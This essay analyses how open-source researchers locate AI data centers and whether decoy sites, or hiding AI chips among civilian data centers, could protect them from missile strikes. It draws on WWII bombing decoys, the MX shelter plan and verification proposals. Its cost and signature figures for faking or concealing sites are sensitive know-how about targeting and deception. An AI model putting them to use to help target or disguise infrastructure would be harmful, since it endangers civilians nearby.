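Public researchers have quickly become better at finding AI data centers. In November 2025, Epoch AI's survey covered an estimated 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, it covered 46 percent across 96 sites, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the missing capacity is probably not secret, since sites below 100 megawatts attract less news and the survey began with the United States. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch AI's data, counted only three Chinese sites among 86 and attributed the low count to the limits of open sources.

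It is harder to tell an AI data center from another kind. The strongest clue is high cooling capacity for the building's size, because AI chips use more power in the same space. At Horinger, only two of the three building zones had enough cooling for AI, so Epoch AI left the third out of its estimate. This clue works for a purpose-built AI campus, but not for AI chips in a building like Amazon's standard design or in a few halls of a large cloud site.

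Pictures also don't show whose computers are inside. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221-megawatt site in Inner Mongolia whose chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. AI companies often rent space and keep the arrangement secret, so an attacker who wanted to stop one company's training run might find a dozen suitable sites without knowing which to strike. Epoch AI doesn't see the chips either. It usually infers their type from the owner's known purchases and the opening date, then calculates their number from the power, so its estimate would be too high if the halls were half empty.

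*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six main ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. It lists satellite images only among the "less robust" supplements. Verifying an agreement is harder than choosing a target, though, because verifiers need to know what the chips are computing, while an attacker only needs to know which building to hit.

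Koopmanschap and Barten note that combining pictures with power records narrows the list more than either does alone, because a building that looks ordinary in one may stand out in the other. Sensors that pick up vibration from compressors and fans could confirm a suspected site, even an underground one, but somebody has to place them nearby. Hundreds of people build a large data center, and others deliver its chips, connect its power and repair its pumps. An intelligence service that recruits one of them may learn more about what is inside than it could from satellite pictures.

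## Whether a decoy data center would be believed

No government, company or analyst appears to have publicly proposed building a decoy AI data center, or accused a rival of building one. Chinese military writers whose work Defense One reviews list missile strikes on data centers among the ways to defeat an enemy's AI. They also want to mislead enemy sensors with false signatures, but the fakes they describe are guns, vehicles and troop units. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists ways to protect American data centers abroad, including underground halls, jamming and air defenses, but not decoys. The lack of public discussion is only weak evidence that no decoy exists, because a state that had built one would not announce it.

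Anyone who wants to judge the idea therefore has to put the case together first. It needs five premises:

1. The rival chooses its targets from signatures that it observes remotely.
2. A defender can copy those signatures for far less than a real site costs.
3. The rival goes on believing the copy through years of construction and operation.
4. The rival is short enough of weapons, time or will that extra aim points matter.
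5. The gain is larger than the cost.

### What a rival can learn without a satellite

Satellite pictures rarely show whose computers are inside a building, so a rival that wants to stop a particular company or military project has to use other sources anyway.

Sales records are probably the hardest of these sources to fake, because so few companies make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, that only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. They cite Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them.

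Suppose a rival knows that a company has bought 300,000 chips and sees five sites that each have the power and cooling for 100,000. It will suspect that two of the sites are empty, but it won't know which two, so it may still have to strike all five. It may not even be sure that any are decoys, because outside estimates of a site's power can be off by 40 percent and real halls can stand half empty for months while chips arrive.

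The count also has gaps. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after more tracing, enough to fill roughly ten 100-megawatt sites. A few decoys could pass as the sites holding those chips, especially if a state owned the decoys and said nothing about them.

Staff are a better source than sales records for learning which building is empty. The electricians, guards and delivery drivers at a data center would notice if no servers ever arrived. Baker and colleagues warn that whistleblower programs depend on how many accomplices a cheating state has and how loyal they are. A decoy's secrecy depends on the same things. A Lawfare article on data centers shared by several companies argues that old-fashioned spying takes far less effort than a complicated hack,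 even for a sophisticated adversary.

Hackers could also expose a decoy. An intruder in the operator's network would expect to find schedules of computing jobs, error logs and orders for spare parts. Communications of the ACM describes decoy servers that companies put on their own networks, where anyone who touches one is probably an intruder because the servers do no useful work. Such a server only has to look real to someone scanning the network. Faking a year of records for 50,000 busy chips would take much more work, though a defender could keep the site's network off the internet, as a secret military site might.

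Company statements are a problem mainly for privately owned decoys. A listed company that told shareholders an empty hall was a working data center would risk a fraud case, and its accounts would not show the billions of dollars of servers that a real one would have. This probably limits full decoys to governments and firms they control. A government can decline to comment, as it would about a real secret site.

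The first premise therefore holds only against some rivals. A major power with spies, hackers and years to prepare would check its satellite pictures against other sources, but a weaker state, or one that has to pick targets within days, might not.

### What a 100-megawatt copy would cost

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a typical AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site costs $4.4 billion, including $3 billion of computing hardware that a decoy could omit. Chip prices give a similar figure. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* puts the chips that Meta is installing at about $60,000 each. If each chip and its share of the server draw two kilowatts, 100 megawatts supports 50,000 chips, worth $3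 billion. Epoch AI's newer *The finances of AI* gives a somewhat lower estimate of $38 billion up front for a one-gigawatt site.

So a complete copy, with everything except the computers, would cost about $1.4 billion, roughly a third of the real thing. Prices vary a lot by place. According to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*, the property firm Cushman & Wakefield puts American and Canadian costs without chips at $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt, or $0.9 billion to $2.3 billion for this site. A copy in Tokyo would cost about $1.5 billion, based on figures in Turner & Townsend's *AI data center rush raises alarm over construction supply chain*. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives $5.5 million to $6.5 million per megawatt for China, so a copy there would cost around $600 million.

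The decoy also has to give off heat. Heaters that draw 100 megawatts all year use 876 gigawatt-hours, which costs about $44 million at $50 per megawatt-hour, or $73 million at the $83 that Epoch AI assumes for American data centers. A careful defender would use less, because real sites do not run at full power all the time. Epoch AI assumes that the computers average 71 percent of their maximum power and that cooling and other equipment add 14 percent to that. The decoy would then need an average of 81 megawatts, which would cost about $35 million a year at the lower price.

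Electricity would cost less than the building. Epoch AI's model puts the yearly charge for a building at about 13 percent of its cost, or $182 million a year for a $1.4 billion copy. The heaters could be simple, since electric boilers could warm the water that goes to the cooling towers and the defender would not need to fill the halls with heaters.

A cryptocurrency mine, whose power demand is just as steady, could serve the same purpose and earn some of the money back. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. A defender who fitted one with the cooling and substation of an AI campus would have a decoy with a real electricity bill and staff. But the staff and the hardware's sellers would know what the machines were.

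The more serious problem is that a decoy takes equipment and power from real sites. According to CRE Daily, buyers wait 60 to 100 weeks for generators and 68 to 113 weeks for pad-mounted transformers, the ground-level boxes that lower the voltage for individual buildings. Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026) describes grid-connected power as increasingly hard to secure, and Brookings notes that a connection can take years in some parts of the United States. A decoy with a working 100-megawatt connection uses capacity that could power 50,000 chips. Running the heaters for only a few hours a day, when satellites pass over, would cut the electricity bill but free no grid capacity, because the utility has to reserve enough for the peak.

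A defender could save money and equipment by copying less of a data center. By Cushman & Wakefield's figures, land, site preparation and the building shell make up 24 percent of the cost without chips, and power equipment makes up another 21 percent. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, a report on an analysis by the investment firm Bernstein, puts cooling at about 4 percent of the cost of a complete data center, or roughly $0.2 billion here.

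| Version of a 100-megawatt site | Up-front cost | Electricity per year, at $50 per megawatt-hour | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real site | $4.4 billion | $35 million | Nothing |
| Complete copy with heaters | About $1.4 billion | $35 million to $44 million | Chips, data traffic, most of the technical staff |
| Building, power equipment and cooling, no heaters | $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion | Little | The above, plus warm equipment, water vapor and a normal electricity bill |
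| Land and building only | $0.2 billion to $0.6 billion | Almost none | The above, plus a substation, generators and fans |

The cheapest version would fool someone who looks only at buildings, but anyone who counts fans, as Epoch AI does, would take it for a warehouse or an unfinished project. The version without heaters would pass a fan count, and small motors could keep the blades turning, but the equipment would look cold in a sharp thermal image.

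Real sites are also becoming less uniform. Cleanview reports that Meta has put tens of thousands of chips in tents beside its data center in New Albany, Ohio, halving construction time. A rival that knows this can no longer dismiss a site as fake because its building is flimsy. But the building is then weak evidence of whether a site is real, so the rival will rely more on power and cooling, which cost more to copy.

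### British decoys of the Second World War

Britain's bombing decoys of the Second World War are the best-documented attempt to protect large fixed sites with false ones. *Multi-disciplinary site investigations of WW2 allied aerial bombing decoy sites* (Wisniewski, Pringle and colleagues, 2025) describes a program of 797 sites that Colonel John Turner, an airfield engineer, began in 1939. Daytime decoys, called K sites, were imitation grass airfields with dummy aircraft, five or six miles from the real airfields. Pen & Sword's *Deceiving Hitler's Bombers* adds that they needed dummy roads, false tracks on the grass and gun posts to look real. Night decoys, called Q sites, were mostly lamps laid out like a runway in a field, with car headlights to imitate taxiing aircraft.

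Captured German airmen told the British they had orders to drop incendiary bombs on any fire they saw, so Turner built sites that could burn on command. After the raid on Coventry in November 1940, he added larger ones, code-named Starfish, to imitate burning cities. In one type of fire, oil and water ran in turn onto burning coal, and the water threw flames up to 40 feet high. A Starfish site near Keele, in Staffordshire, later gained lamps that imitated a colliery and the glow of its trains. Germany also used fire decoys, usually two to five miles from the place they protected, according to *German Decoy Targets* in Tactical and Technical Trends, a wartime American bulletin.

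The British decoys drew bombs. Wisniewski and colleagues report that 521 attacks on the night sites diverted around 900 tonnes of bombs, and 47 attacks on the daytime airfields diverted 117 tonnes. Kent Archaeological Society's *Discovering Kent’s wartime airfields that never were* gives 859.65 tonnes for the same number of night attacks. The average night attack dropped about 1.7 tonnes, probably the load of one or two bombers. Wisniewski and colleagues also cite an estimate that the whole program diverted 5 percent of the German bombing effort.

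Decoys did much better than that on some nights. *The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications* (Collier, 1957), part of Britain's official history, records that crews lit 17 decoy fires in March 1941 and that 16 had some success. Two of them, at Cardiff and Bristol, together drew more than 170 high-explosive bombs. Pen & Sword describes a raid on Portsmouth a month later in which 144 aircraft dropped only eight bombs on the city. The rest fell on or near a decoy or in the sea, so the decoy's share is unknown.

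These estimates come from the side that built the decoys, and some of the bombs in nearby fields may simply have missed the real target. But the British could inspect the ground afterward, which the Ukrainians often cannot do, although inspections do not always settle the matter. Archaeologists who surveyed the first Starfish site, on the Mendip Hills, in 1992 found no surviving craters, despite local claims that bombs had hit it.

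The night decoys worked because crews had trouble finding their targets. A German navigator knew roughly where Bristol was, but in darkness and cloud he could mistake a fire in a field for the burning city, and the decoy only had to mislead him for a few minutes. A modern missile flies to coordinates, so a fire elsewhere would not divert it. A decoy data center has to mislead the rival about what a building is, and it has to do so for years.

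The imitation airfields were closer to that task, because they had to fool pilots in daylight. They received only about 8 percent of the recorded attacks, but most German raids came at night, so the low share doesn't prove that daytime pilots saw through them. But grass airfields were unusually easy to copy, since the real ones were mostly grass.

### Keeping up the pretense for years

A decoy would first have to pass for a real site through almost two years of construction. Its foundations would have to suit rows of servers, and its substation and cooling equipment would have to arrive in a sensible order. Local politics would make this harder in the United States. Brookings reports that several states are considering a moratorium on new data centers and that some counties already have one. A proposal for a 100-megawatt site could lead to public hearings about its water use, noise and effect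 on electricity prices, where officials would have to lie or be deceived themselves. A government that can approve a site without hearings would avoid this problem.

After it opens, a decoy has to change over time as a real data center would. Epoch AI's cost model covers lifetimes of three to seven years for computing equipment, and newer chips often need more cooling in the same space, so a real campus will probably go through at least one round of deliveries and rebuilding within a decade. If a decoy never changes, a rival may conclude that it is fake or that its chips are obsolete, and in either case will make it a lower-priority target.

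A decoy data center seems most likely to fail because someone tells the rival about it. Suppose 500 people know that the halls are empty and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of telling the rival. The chance that at least one of them does is 39 percent in the first year and 78 percent over three years. If only 50 people know, the three-year chance falls to 14 percent. A defender would therefore try to keep the secret from builders and utility workers, who could finish their jobs without learning that no servers were coming. Guards, technicians and managers would find out.

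Commercial analysts would also examine the site. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model of data center construction, based partly on satellite images, and that customers use such information for forecasting and business intelligence. An analyst forecasting chip sales would want to know who was supplying a new 100-megawatt site and might find no supplier, and the rival could then buy the same information.

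A decoy does not have to convince the rival completely, though. Suppose an attacker plans to fire four $2 million missiles at every site it strikes. If a real site is worth $4.4 billion, spending $8 million on a strike is worthwhile even if there is only a 0.2 percent chance that the site is real. An attacker with plenty of missiles might strike a suspected decoy just to be safe, as Haun's fellow pilots did in Kosovo. But it would then strike the real sites too, so the decoy would not protect them.

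### How many sites a rival would strike

A rival attacking a few large buildings that cannot move is unlikely to run short of missiles or time, because it can prepare its target list in peacetime and strike everything on it.

Brookings notes that the available defenses may not be reliable against sustained swarms of cheap drones. An attacker that can use drones instead of $2 million missiles is even less likely to run short of weapons. Strong air defenses would help only if they covered the decoys as well as the real sites.

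An attacker would probably be limited most by its willingness to strike. Suppose one nuclear-armed state wants to set back another's AI program without starting a larger war. It might be willing to strike three buildings at night but not ten, because ten strikes would kill more people and look like the opening of a general attack. Decoys could matter in this case by adding to the number of buildings it would have to hit. A cautious attacker would also worry about announcing a successful strike and then learning that it had hit an empty building. It might instead turn to sabotage, hacking or pressure on chip suppliers, and decoys do little against these.

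A decoy also endangers people nearby. Britain put its fire decoys in open country and built blast-resistant shelters for the crews. A convincing decoy data center would need people on site every day and would often be near a town.

### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

An inflatable launcher can make an attacker spend 20 to 200 times its price. A complete copy of a data center reverses this, since four missiles costing $8 million in total would destroy a decoy worth $1.4 billion. Such a decoy is worthwhile only if it saves enough real computing from attack.

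Suppose a defender has five 100-megawatt sites, and a rival is willing to strike only three. Every strike destroys its target. As decoys, the defender could build five complete copies for $7 billion or five bare buildings for $2 billion. It could instead spend the same money on real data centers at $4.4 billion per 100 megawatts. Assume for now that the rival cannot tell the decoys from real sites and strikes the largest sites when it has a choice.

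| How the defender spends its money | Working megawatts if no attack comes | Working megawatts after three strikes, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 500 | 200 |
| $7 billion on five complete copies | 500 | 350 |
| $7 billion on real sites | 659 | 359 |
| $2 billion on five bare buildings | 500 | 350 |
| $2 billion on a real site | 545 | 245 |

The complete copies are a bad purchase because building extra real sites instead would leave the defender with slightly more computing after an attack and much more if no attack comes. Even if AI computing is worth far more than it costs, that doesn't strengthen the case for decoys, because only real sites produce computing.

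The bare buildings do better if the rival believes in them. They leave 105 more megawatts than the real site would after an attack, but 45 fewer if there is no attack. On these numbers, they are the better choice only if the chance of an attack is above about 30 percent. That threshold rises to 45 percent if the rival sees through half of them. Bare buildings are also the decoys a rival is most likely to see through, because they have no cooling or substation.

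This comparison assumes that the defender can buy chips, but a country with plenty of power and builders may be unable to get enough of them, perhaps because of export controls. Such a country gives up less by leaving halls empty, because it has no spare chips to put in them, and it could fill them later if chips became available. At Chinese prices, five complete copies would cost about $3 billion. Decoy data centers make the most sense in this situation, though a rival that enforced the export controls would have a good idea of how few chips the country had.

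### Smaller deceptions

Instead of building a false site, a defender could try to mislead the rival about a real one. On a campus with five similar halls, it might fill two with chips and leave three empty. Builders often open large campuses in stages, so empty halls are normal and their staff need no cover story. If all five halls share one cooling system and the operator runs its fans evenly, counting fans would not show which halls are in use.

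If the attacker hits two of the five halls at random, it will destroy an average of 0.8 of the two that matter. But it can avoid guessing by hitting the substation or cooling that all five share. The chips would survive, and the owner could move them to another site or wait for new transformers, which may take more than a year to arrive. Hiding the right halls therefore protects the $3 billion of hardware better than it protects the hardware's work.

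Exaggerating a site's capacity would be even cheaper. Based on Bernstein's 4 percent figure, cooling costs about $1.8 million per megawatt, so an owner could add 50 megawatts of unneeded cooling for around $90 million. An analyst who relied on fans would then raise the capacity estimate by roughly 50 megawatts. Epoch AI often has other evidence to compare, but some unused cooling would not look strange because real sites commonly use only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity.

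Making one data center look larger might draw an attack there while most of the chips were somewhere else. It might also impress a rival in negotiations. But a rival that believed the deception might speed up its own program to keep pace, or strike sooner than it otherwise would have.

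## Hiding real AI computing among ordinary data centers

To make a rival waste its strikes, a state could put its most important chips in one of the data centers its companies already run for banks, shops and hospitals, rather than build empty halls. The rival would see all the buildings but have to guess which one holds those chips. The others would not be decoys in the strict sense, because nobody built them to attract a strike, and they would cost the state nothing extra because their customers already pay for them.

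The United States once planned something similar for nuclear missiles.

### The MX shelters

By the late 1970s, Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy most American land-based missiles in their silos, so President Carter's administration planned to move 200 new MX missiles, each with ten warheads, among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditing office, GAO, describes a separate cluster of 23 shelters, about 6,000 feet apart, for each missile. If one warhead could destroy one shelter, a Soviet attacker would need 4,600 warheads to be sure of destroying all the missiles, instead of the 200 needed if their locations were known. GAO called this uncertainty about location an "absolute requirement."

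To keep the missiles' locations secret, a closed transporter would carry either a missile on its launcher or a simulator of the same weight, about 500,000 pounds, from shelter to shelter. An observer would not know which it had dropped off. If the Air Force suspected that the Soviets had found the missiles, it could move all 200 in about nine hours.

The simulator also had to match features of the missile that were harder to copy than its weight. GAO had warned in its February 1980 report, *The MX Weapon System*, that the Air Force would have to mask many signatures. A year later the Air Force still had not decided how to remove the remaining differences between the two.

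Agents on the ground were another danger, because the public could freely enter the land outside the fenced shelters and anyone could leave a sensor beside a road. The Air Force considered asking for a law making it a felony to use such sensors. It also considered taking rights over land within 150 feet of the shelters and roads, so that it could search there and seize what it found. An official told GAO that prospectors could still use their own instruments.

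GAO reported that developing, buying and running the system until 2000 would cost about $34 billion in 1978 dollars, or about $70 billion with expected inflation, not counting the warheads. Construction made up $9.5 billion of this, or about $2 million per shelter including roads and bases.

Hiding the missiles also complicated arms control. The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited each side's launchers, and each side checked the other mainly by satellite. American planners intended to let the Soviets count the missiles without learning where they were. Crews would assemble the missiles in a separate area in view of satellites, drive them to their clusters on a special road, and close a barrier behind them. The launchers were too large and heavy to leave by any other route, and opening the barrier would leave a visible mark.

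Each shelter would also have two ports in its roof. At least once a year, crews would clear away five feet of earth and open the ports so Soviet satellites could see inside. Presumably they would then have moved the missile again. The barriers, ports and similar features would have cost about $1 billion. GAO thought the controlled assembly should be enough to reveal any extra missiles, and the ports looked unnecessary.

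The Soviet Union objected that every shelter counted as a launcher, which would have put the United States far over the treaty's limits. American negotiators replied that a shelter could not fire anything until a transporter brought it a launcher. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was more concerned about what would happen if the Soviets copied the idea. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of OTA's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), warned that a Soviet shelter system would have roads, shelters and crews for far more missiles than a treaty allowed. Moscow could then break the treaty openly by deploying stockpiled missiles, or secretly by adding a few that satellites might never find.

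On October 2, 1981, President Reagan rejected the plan and "any other scheme for multiple protective shelters" (Reagan Library, 1981). The administration chose instead to harden existing silos and put at least 100 MX missiles in them while it looked for a permanent solution (Medalia, *The MX Basing Debate*, 1981). Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said this would cut MX spending by $16 billion to $17 billion over six years (Oregon Daily Emerald, 1981).

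The shelters also had to outnumber the Soviet warheads that could attack them, and GAO pointed out that without a treaty the Soviets could build more warheads. The United States never ratified SALT II. Air Force officials estimated that keeping up with even a moderate Soviet buildup would add $13 billion to $31 billion to the cost. The Pentagon argued that a shelter would cost no more than the warhead needed to destroy it, but many experts disagreed. *Thinking about Strategic Defense*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports that OTA, the Pentagon's head of research and the expert Townes Panel all concluded that the Soviets could add warheads faster and more cheaply than the United States could add shelters. Weinberger had set up the panel in March 1981. The Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment* treats its creation as a sign that the new administration already doubted the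 plan, partly for political reasons. Residents of Nevada and Utah had objected to the amount of water the plan would use.

Nobody built the shelters, so nobody found out whether the Air Force could have kept the secret.

### How many buildings look alike

A data center operator would have some advantages over the Air Force. It would not need a 200-foot transporter, because it can move a computing job to another site over fiber if that site has enough suitable chips. It would not need simulators either, because the other buildings would be real data centers, with real staff, deliveries and electricity bills. But the Air Force could build 23 shelters for every missile, whereas the operator can use only the similar buildings that already exist.

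In the best-known count, a 2023 study, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts but only 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts. They gave the second range a 70 percent chance of containing the true number, but thought it was probably too low because it missed Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves.

The numbers have grown since then, especially in China. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the commercial intelligence firm Strider and the American policy group SCSP, identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centers from public sources, 106 of them operating and 101 announced. The operating and announced counts each more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. The 184 sites with a known capacity total more than 750 exaflops, or about four each. An exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second, and an H100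 chip does about a thousandth of that in the 16-bit arithmetic such totals usually refer to. The average site would match about 4,000 H100s and draw roughly 4 megawatts, or somewhat more with less efficient Chinese chips. Most of these sites would be too small to serve as cover for a 100-megawatt cluster.

The table shows that larger sites have fewer data centers of similar size to hide among. The last column assumes that a rival strikes ten sites at random and destroys all ten.

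| Size of site | Number worldwide | Chance that ten random strikes hit one particular site |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 megawatts (2023) | 10,000 to 30,000 | 0.1 percent or less |
| Above 10 megawatts (2023) | 335 to 1,325 | 0.8 to 3 percent |
| In Epoch AI's survey of the largest AI sites (December 2026) | 96 | 10 percent |
| About a gigawatt (December 2026) | A handful | Close to 100 percent |

The third row is a minimum, because the survey covers only about half of the world's AI computing. But the table also overstates the defender's protection, because a rival would search only the country it wanted to attack. If that country had a third of the sites above 10 megawatts, it would have 110 to 440 of them, and the chance of a hit would rise to between 2 and 9 percent. Many of those buildings would also lack the dense cooling that AI chips need, so an analyst could rule them out. The best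 natural cover is a building like Amazon's standard data center, whose power is hard to judge from outside.

A data center of a given size becomes less conspicuous over time as more sites reach that size. At the doubling rate that Epoch AI found, the largest site in mid-2024 would have had about 130 megawatts, and a site of that size stands out much less today. Koopmanschap and Barten add that better algorithms and chips keep shrinking the facility needed for a given AI capability. A state that only wanted to match last year's best models could therefore hide among many more buildings than one that wanted to train the world's most advanced model. It could also split a large training run among smaller sites, but the run would be slower and less efficient.

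Hiding among a few hundred ordinary data centers would not stop an attacker in a full-scale war. Firing four $2 million missiles at each of 110 to 440 sites would take 440 to 1,760 missiles and cost $0.9 billion to $3.5 billion. Russia's missile orders alone would be enough to do this twice. Like purpose-built decoys, ordinary data centers help mainly against a rival that is short of weapons or wants to strike only a few targets.

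### The claim about Beijing Military City

The most specific public claim about a hidden AI site concerns a military complex under construction in southwest Beijing. The Financial Times reported that it covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground building. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council giving a personal opinion, argues in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could hide a data center campus for developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can).

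Webster argues that a command center would explain the guards and secrecy, so nobody would ask why a computing site needed them. The complex has room to expand, and a nearby lake could cool the computers and partly hide their heat. Webster also points out that training works best when all the chips are in one place, which favors a single very large site.

Webster's search found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. He describes the search as preliminary and non-specialist, and notes that a government committed to such a program would try to conceal it. Finding nothing still makes the claim less likely, by an amount that depends on how good the search was. Suppose the claim started with a 5 percent chance of being true. If a careful search had a 70 percent chance of finding a real campus, finding nothing would lower the claim's chance to about 1.6 percent. If a quick search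 had a 20 percent chance of finding one, finding nothing would lower it to about 4 percent.

The supply of chips is stronger evidence against a very large campus. A gigawatt site would hold about a million H100s or their equivalent, nearly all of the 1.12 million chips without a named owner that Epoch AI attributes to China. A 100-megawatt site would need about 9 percent of them, which is much more plausible. More generally, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state is actively concealing it, though they consider the upper end difficult.

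The lake would probably not hide the heat from a gigawatt of computing either. If it covered one square kilometer, the computers would heat its surface as strongly as midday sunlight, day and night. A lake that stayed warm through a Beijing winter would be easy to notice in thermal images.

Webster also compares the complex with Meta's planned Louisiana campus, which he puts at about 92 acres. That figure matches the 4 million square feet of floor space Meta announced for the buildings, while the land covers more than 2,000 acres. The Beijing complex is still large enough for a big data center, but not many times larger than necessary.

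Even if the claim were true, the complex would be a strange place to hide chips from a missile strike, because an enemy at war with China would probably want to attack a military command center anyway. Deep construction might still protect the chips. The location makes more sense for keeping the program secret from foreign governments in peacetime.

A Chinese government-affiliated institute counted more than 250 AI data centers built or under construction by mid-2024, over 40 more than Strider and SCSP list. Their list includes only Chinese-owned sites that Strider could identify, so the difference may only reflect missing records and is not evidence of hidden sites.

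### Ordinary data centers as suspected targets

An empty MX shelter in the desert would have held nothing anyone needed, but an ordinary data center holds bank accounts, medical records and delivery orders, and people work there. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 interrupted banking and payments across the Gulf. If a rival attacked 23 similar buildings to be sure of hitting the one with the AI computing, the other 22 strikes would do similar damage.

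Hiding important chips among civilian ones also uses the law of war differently from a plywood launcher. The launcher is meant to draw an attack, while a disguised data center discourages one because the rival believes, or has to allow, that the building is civilian. Additional Protocol I permits attacks only on military objectives and, in cases of doubt, presumes that a building normally used for civilian purposes is civilian. A rival that obeyed this rule could not bomb all 23 buildings just because one of them might matter. Hiding the chips this way would therefore give less protection against an enemy that ignores the law.

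Hiding AI chips among ordinary data centers is not necessarily perfidy, because it does not in itself kill, injure or capture anyone. But under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, defenders must also avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas as far as feasible. That rule covers a cluster that plans air strikes, which is a military objective, but the status of one that trains a commercial model is much less clear.

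Suspicion can fall on data centers that do no military work. Strider and SCSP found that at least 88 of the 856 organizations involved in China's AI data centers, about one in ten, had documented ties to the Chinese military, its defense industry or groups under American sanctions. A foreign planner who could not tell which buildings served the military might suspect all 207, including those that serve only universities and local firms. Even without a war, the operators of those buildings could expect more hacking and spying, and they would probably lose some customers.

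Keeping the secret would also restrict people who have nothing to do with it. The Air Force considered new criminal penalties to stop people from planting sensors in the Nevada desert. If a government hid AI chips among ordinary data centers, building permits, water applications and local reporters could reveal which site held them. Restricting information about that site alone would single it out, so the government would have to restrict information about all the data centers. Residents might then be unable to find out how much water a planned data center would use, even if it held none of the hidden chips.

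A government might also have to decide whose buildings to defend. In the MX debate, planners proposed hiding one short-range interceptor in each cluster. If the Soviets fired 23 warheads at a cluster's 23 shelters, the interceptor would ignore 22 of them and stop the one heading for the missile. Medalia explains that the Soviets would then need another 23 warheads, so a single interceptor would double the number needed. An air defense battery covering a region full of data centers could save its interceptors in the same way, but the government would then be choosing to let missiles hit banks' and hospitals' computers.

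### Agreements that rely on satellites

Proposals for international limits on AI depend on finding the places where it runs. Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking what known data centers do and making sure nobody has hidden others. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list satellite images and other remote sensing first among the methods a country can use without another's permission. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what governments tell it about nuclear activities and to plan inspections.

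Wasil and colleagues recommend that countries promise not to interfere with such monitoring, as the United States and Russia did in the START nuclear treaties. SALT II contained a similar promise and banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification. Under rules like these, a company could still run AI chips in a building that happened to look like any other, but a government that altered a building to mislead satellites would break the agreement.

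The MX planners tried to satisfy both needs by making the number of missiles public and the locations secret. A limit on the total number of AI chips could work similarly. Few factories make the chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave, much as Soviet satellites would have counted missiles at the assembly area. Inspectors would not need to know which building each chip went to, as long as they could be confident that no uncounted chips existed.

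Limits on what the chips compute are much harder to combine with secret locations. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which every chip sits in a monitored facility, with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. Seven of the eight proposals they compare include a registry of where chips are. An attacker could use such a registry as a target list, so a government that feared an attack would hesitate to hand it over. If it did hand it over, it would depend on the inspectors to keep it secret. Baker and colleagues put a lot of work into protecting confidential models, data and code during inspections, but protecting locations is a separate problem.

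OTA's worry about spare shelters applies here too. A country with many data centers that had power and cooling but few chips could obey a limit for years, then fill the halls from a stockpile within months. The empty halls would confuse an attacker, but they would also make the country's promises harder to trust.

A country that hides computing should expect others to do the same. OTA noted that negotiators had to judge every American procedure for counting MX missiles by how it would work if the Soviets adopted it. It also saw that neither side could easily stop building. The Americans would need more shelters until the shelters outnumbered Soviet warheads, and the Soviets would keep adding warheads until they were sure shelter construction had ended. A government that cannot count a rival's hidden chips faces similar pressure, because it may overestimate their number and build more of its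 own.
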